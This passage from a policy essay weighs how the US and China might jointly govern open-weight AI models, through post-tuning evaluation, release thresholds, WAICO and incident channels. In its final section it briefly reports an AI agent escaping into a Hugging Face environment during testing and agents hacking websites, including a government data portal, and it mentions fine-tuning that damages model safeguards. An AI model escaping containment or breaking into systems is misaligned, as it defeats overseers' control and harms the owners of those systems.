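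China has begun to attach some conditions to open-source AI. Its planning ministry has linked open-source sharing to compliance systems, and a standards body is drafting rules on release and reuse, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. By late October, China also had new export controls on AI, which AI Safety in China described as "not the end of open weight". Such controls may have little to do with safety. When possible restrictions were reported earlier in the year, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* could not tell whether they reflected concern about alignment or about know-how leaking abroad.

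China could now also promote its standards through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the members. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Brazil and ten African countries, and reports that the UN Secretary-General attended the signing.

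WAICO could be a useful place to agree on a post-tuning test, because many of its members will probably adapt Chinese models to their own languages and public services. It is less likely to produce a release threshold, because countries that join an organisation to gain access to AI have little reason to ask its host to publish less. The Homeland Security News Wire article raises the possibility that an organisation able to spread Chinese models could also ration them. A release rule might then decide which countries received the best models and do little to reduce the risk.

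### American policy and the countries in between

American policy favours open-weight models, particularly American ones. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration said open models have "geostrategic value" and promised them a supportive environment. The Energy Department has since started an initiative to promote them. Policymakers in Washington have spent months debating whether to ban or restrict Chinese models, and officials worry that the United States is losing control of the technology that other countries build on.

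Loke and Casper note that an executive order of June 2, 2026, set up evaluations of high-risk frontier models before deployment. These could be a basis for a common test with China, but they are voluntary for developers. A ban on Chinese models would be a poor basis for any agreement. Chinese developers would have no reason to make their models safer, since safer models would still be banned, and American-made models with the same weaknesses would remain legal.

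Many other countries depend on models from both powers. In March 2026 Rakuten launched Japan's largest model, which was partly funded by a government programme. Its configuration files showed that it was built on DeepSeek V3. Another model with Japanese government funding, from the laboratory Abeja, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, as is Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion. Loke and Casper report that Chinese companies made 41% of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, although China bans the site.

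These governments are in effect paying for downstream modification, so a rule on post-tuning evaluation would protect their citizens and their investment. It would also let them find out whether a fault came from the foreign base model or from local training. A release threshold would be much less attractive to them because it would leave them more dependent on closed American services, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic showed how suddenly those can disappear. They will probably support shared tests long before they support limits on release, unless the limits come with a guarantee of access.

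### Whether the two powers share an interest

Loke and Casper make the most direct case for an agreement on open weights. They argue that the US and China both want open models to flourish, and that both therefore have a strong interest in avoiding a "Chernobyl Moment", a serious incident that would probably cause a public backlash in both countries and endanger the whole field. In their view, neither country can prevent one alone, because published models cross borders easily. Loke and Casper also argue that open models spread their benefits around the world, which makes the contest look less like a race with one winner, and that compliance is easy to check.

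They propose starting with a technical working group that would meet regularly, take advice from leading developers and compare concerns. If that went well, the two countries could write shared standards for high-risk open models and later discuss red lines for closed ones too.

Both countries seem to have a real interest in avoiding a disaster, but they may not want the same remedy. China would have to hold back its best models, whereas most leading American companies already keep theirs closed. If a Chinese model contributed to a disaster, American sellers of closed models might gain customers, while China could face recriminations, which Webster compares to those over Covid. China therefore has a reason to prevent such a disaster even without an American agreement, and that is probably a firmer basis for restraint than a bargain.

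Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that mutual standards are easier to accept when the United States and China both publish frontier open-weight models, because their commitments are then comparable. If only China has such models, an American proposal to limit them will look like a pretext for holding back Chinese industry. Hedlin proposes that the US government commit tens of billions of dollars to buying safe, capable open models from American developers. The reasoning about comparable commitments is sound, but the plan is risky because it would add powerful models to the public supply before anyone has shown that their safeguards can survive fine-tuning.

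### Objections to a common standard

Loke and Casper warn that either the United States or China might use safety standards as a weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander think technical exchanges should cover the security of open models, but that American negotiators should not press China to restrict them. They expect Beijing to see such pressure as a disguised attempt to weaken its industry. They prefer parallel action, in which each side explains what it is doing about a risk and neither makes its precautions conditional on the other's. This approach is close to what ChinaTalk calls "demonstrated" cooperation, and it would work better for post-tuning tests than for a release threshold.

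Chinese scholar Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on model evaluation and incident reporting. But she warned in May that AI security should not become an all-purpose justification for restricting open-source models and scientific exchange, and that China would not accept compliance frameworks defined by the United States alone. The choice of benchmark can also cause suspicion. Loke and Casper mention that CAISI's tests of open models such as DeepSeek's use American models as the benchmark. A fixed standard that the American and Chinese governments had both helped write, and that applied equally to American models, would be easier to defend.

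A separate objection concerns digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask how a ban on open-weight models would affect it, and whether anyone could implement one. A government that holds a model's weights can keep running and tuning the model whatever the United States or China decides. A release threshold negotiated by those two countries would take this independence away from others for the newest models, while the two would keep theirs.

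A threshold also raises a concern about concentrated power, because it would leave the most capable models with a few companies and the governments that can command them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses Mythos to help organisations secure their software, is an example of selective access. MacCarthy and Schonander report that it had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Cai argues that AI governance cannot become a closed club and must include poorer countries.

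One answer would be to guarantee defenders everywhere some access to any model that a threshold kept closed. Without shared access, the threshold would be hard to justify to the countries it excluded. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum on the Beijing summit, thinks Washington should at least consider including China in such an arrangement for defensive uses. But he also calls Chinese access to the latest American models "politically radioactive", and it probably is hard to justify in Washington at the moment.

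### What could make fine-tuning a priority

Governments react quickly to specific events. Anthropic announced Mythos about five weeks before the Beijing summit. In July, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into a Hugging Face environment during testing, which Tsinghua CISS, a Beijing security studies centre, cites as a reason for closer contact between the United States and China. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In September, the two countries agreed to set up their incident channel. One worry is that a government might mistake such an accident for a deliberate attack.

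None of these events began with narrow fine-tuning. In the Hugging Face incident, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the agent, which complicates the case against open weights.

Fine-tuning would get similar attention only if investigators showed that a tuned model did the harm and that the original would not have. This is fairly simple on a hosted service, because the host can give both models the same prompts. With a downloaded model, investigators would first have to seize a copy from the person who altered it. Without that comparison, the public would probably blame AI in general, or the company whose name was on the base model.

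The kind of incident would also affect which rule governments chose. A terrorist attack that used an open model with its safeguards removed would strengthen the case for a release threshold. If criminals had tuned a hosted model under a false name, customer checks would be the natural response. Patient deaths caused by a carelessly tuned medical assistant would be the clearest argument for post-tuning evaluation, but countries might treat them as an ordinary product-safety matter, pass separate national laws and see no need to negotiate.

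Five months after the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They adopted a convention on the safety of the plants themselves in 1994. After a disaster involving a fine-tuned model, states might similarly require prompt reporting first and agree on rules for testing and release only years later.

Public anger could speed this up, as Loke and Casper expect, but people can fear AI in general without wanting rules on fine-tuning. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast may never have heard of fine-tuning. That person might support a limit on open models and still object to giving a passport scan to a company that fine-tunes them. A useful poll would have to describe a particular rule and the burden it imposes, for instance by asking whether small firms should pay for safety tests before they offer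 a fine-tuned medical assistant.

A government might also worry about its own models. Both powers are testing what frontier models can do in offensive hacking, according to Axios, and the US National Security Agency was already trying out Mythos in May. An agency that tuned a model to exploit software flaws would be training it on material similar to the insecure-code dataset. Stating a legitimate purpose in the training examples might prevent the damage, as it did in GPT-4o, but it did not in Nadaf's smaller model. An agency that relied on such a model would have its own reason to test it on subjects far from hacking, whatever other countries did.

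Such a failure would probably remain secret, so it would create little public pressure for a rule. It might also make the government insist on exempting military models from any agreement. The military disputes that have become public are about other issues. For example, the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War in early 2026 was about using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

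Still, private worry could make governments more willing to share safety techniques. Hedlin points out that the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. A method for detecting damage after fine-tuning would be easier to share than most military technology, because each country could run it on its own models and keep the results to itself.
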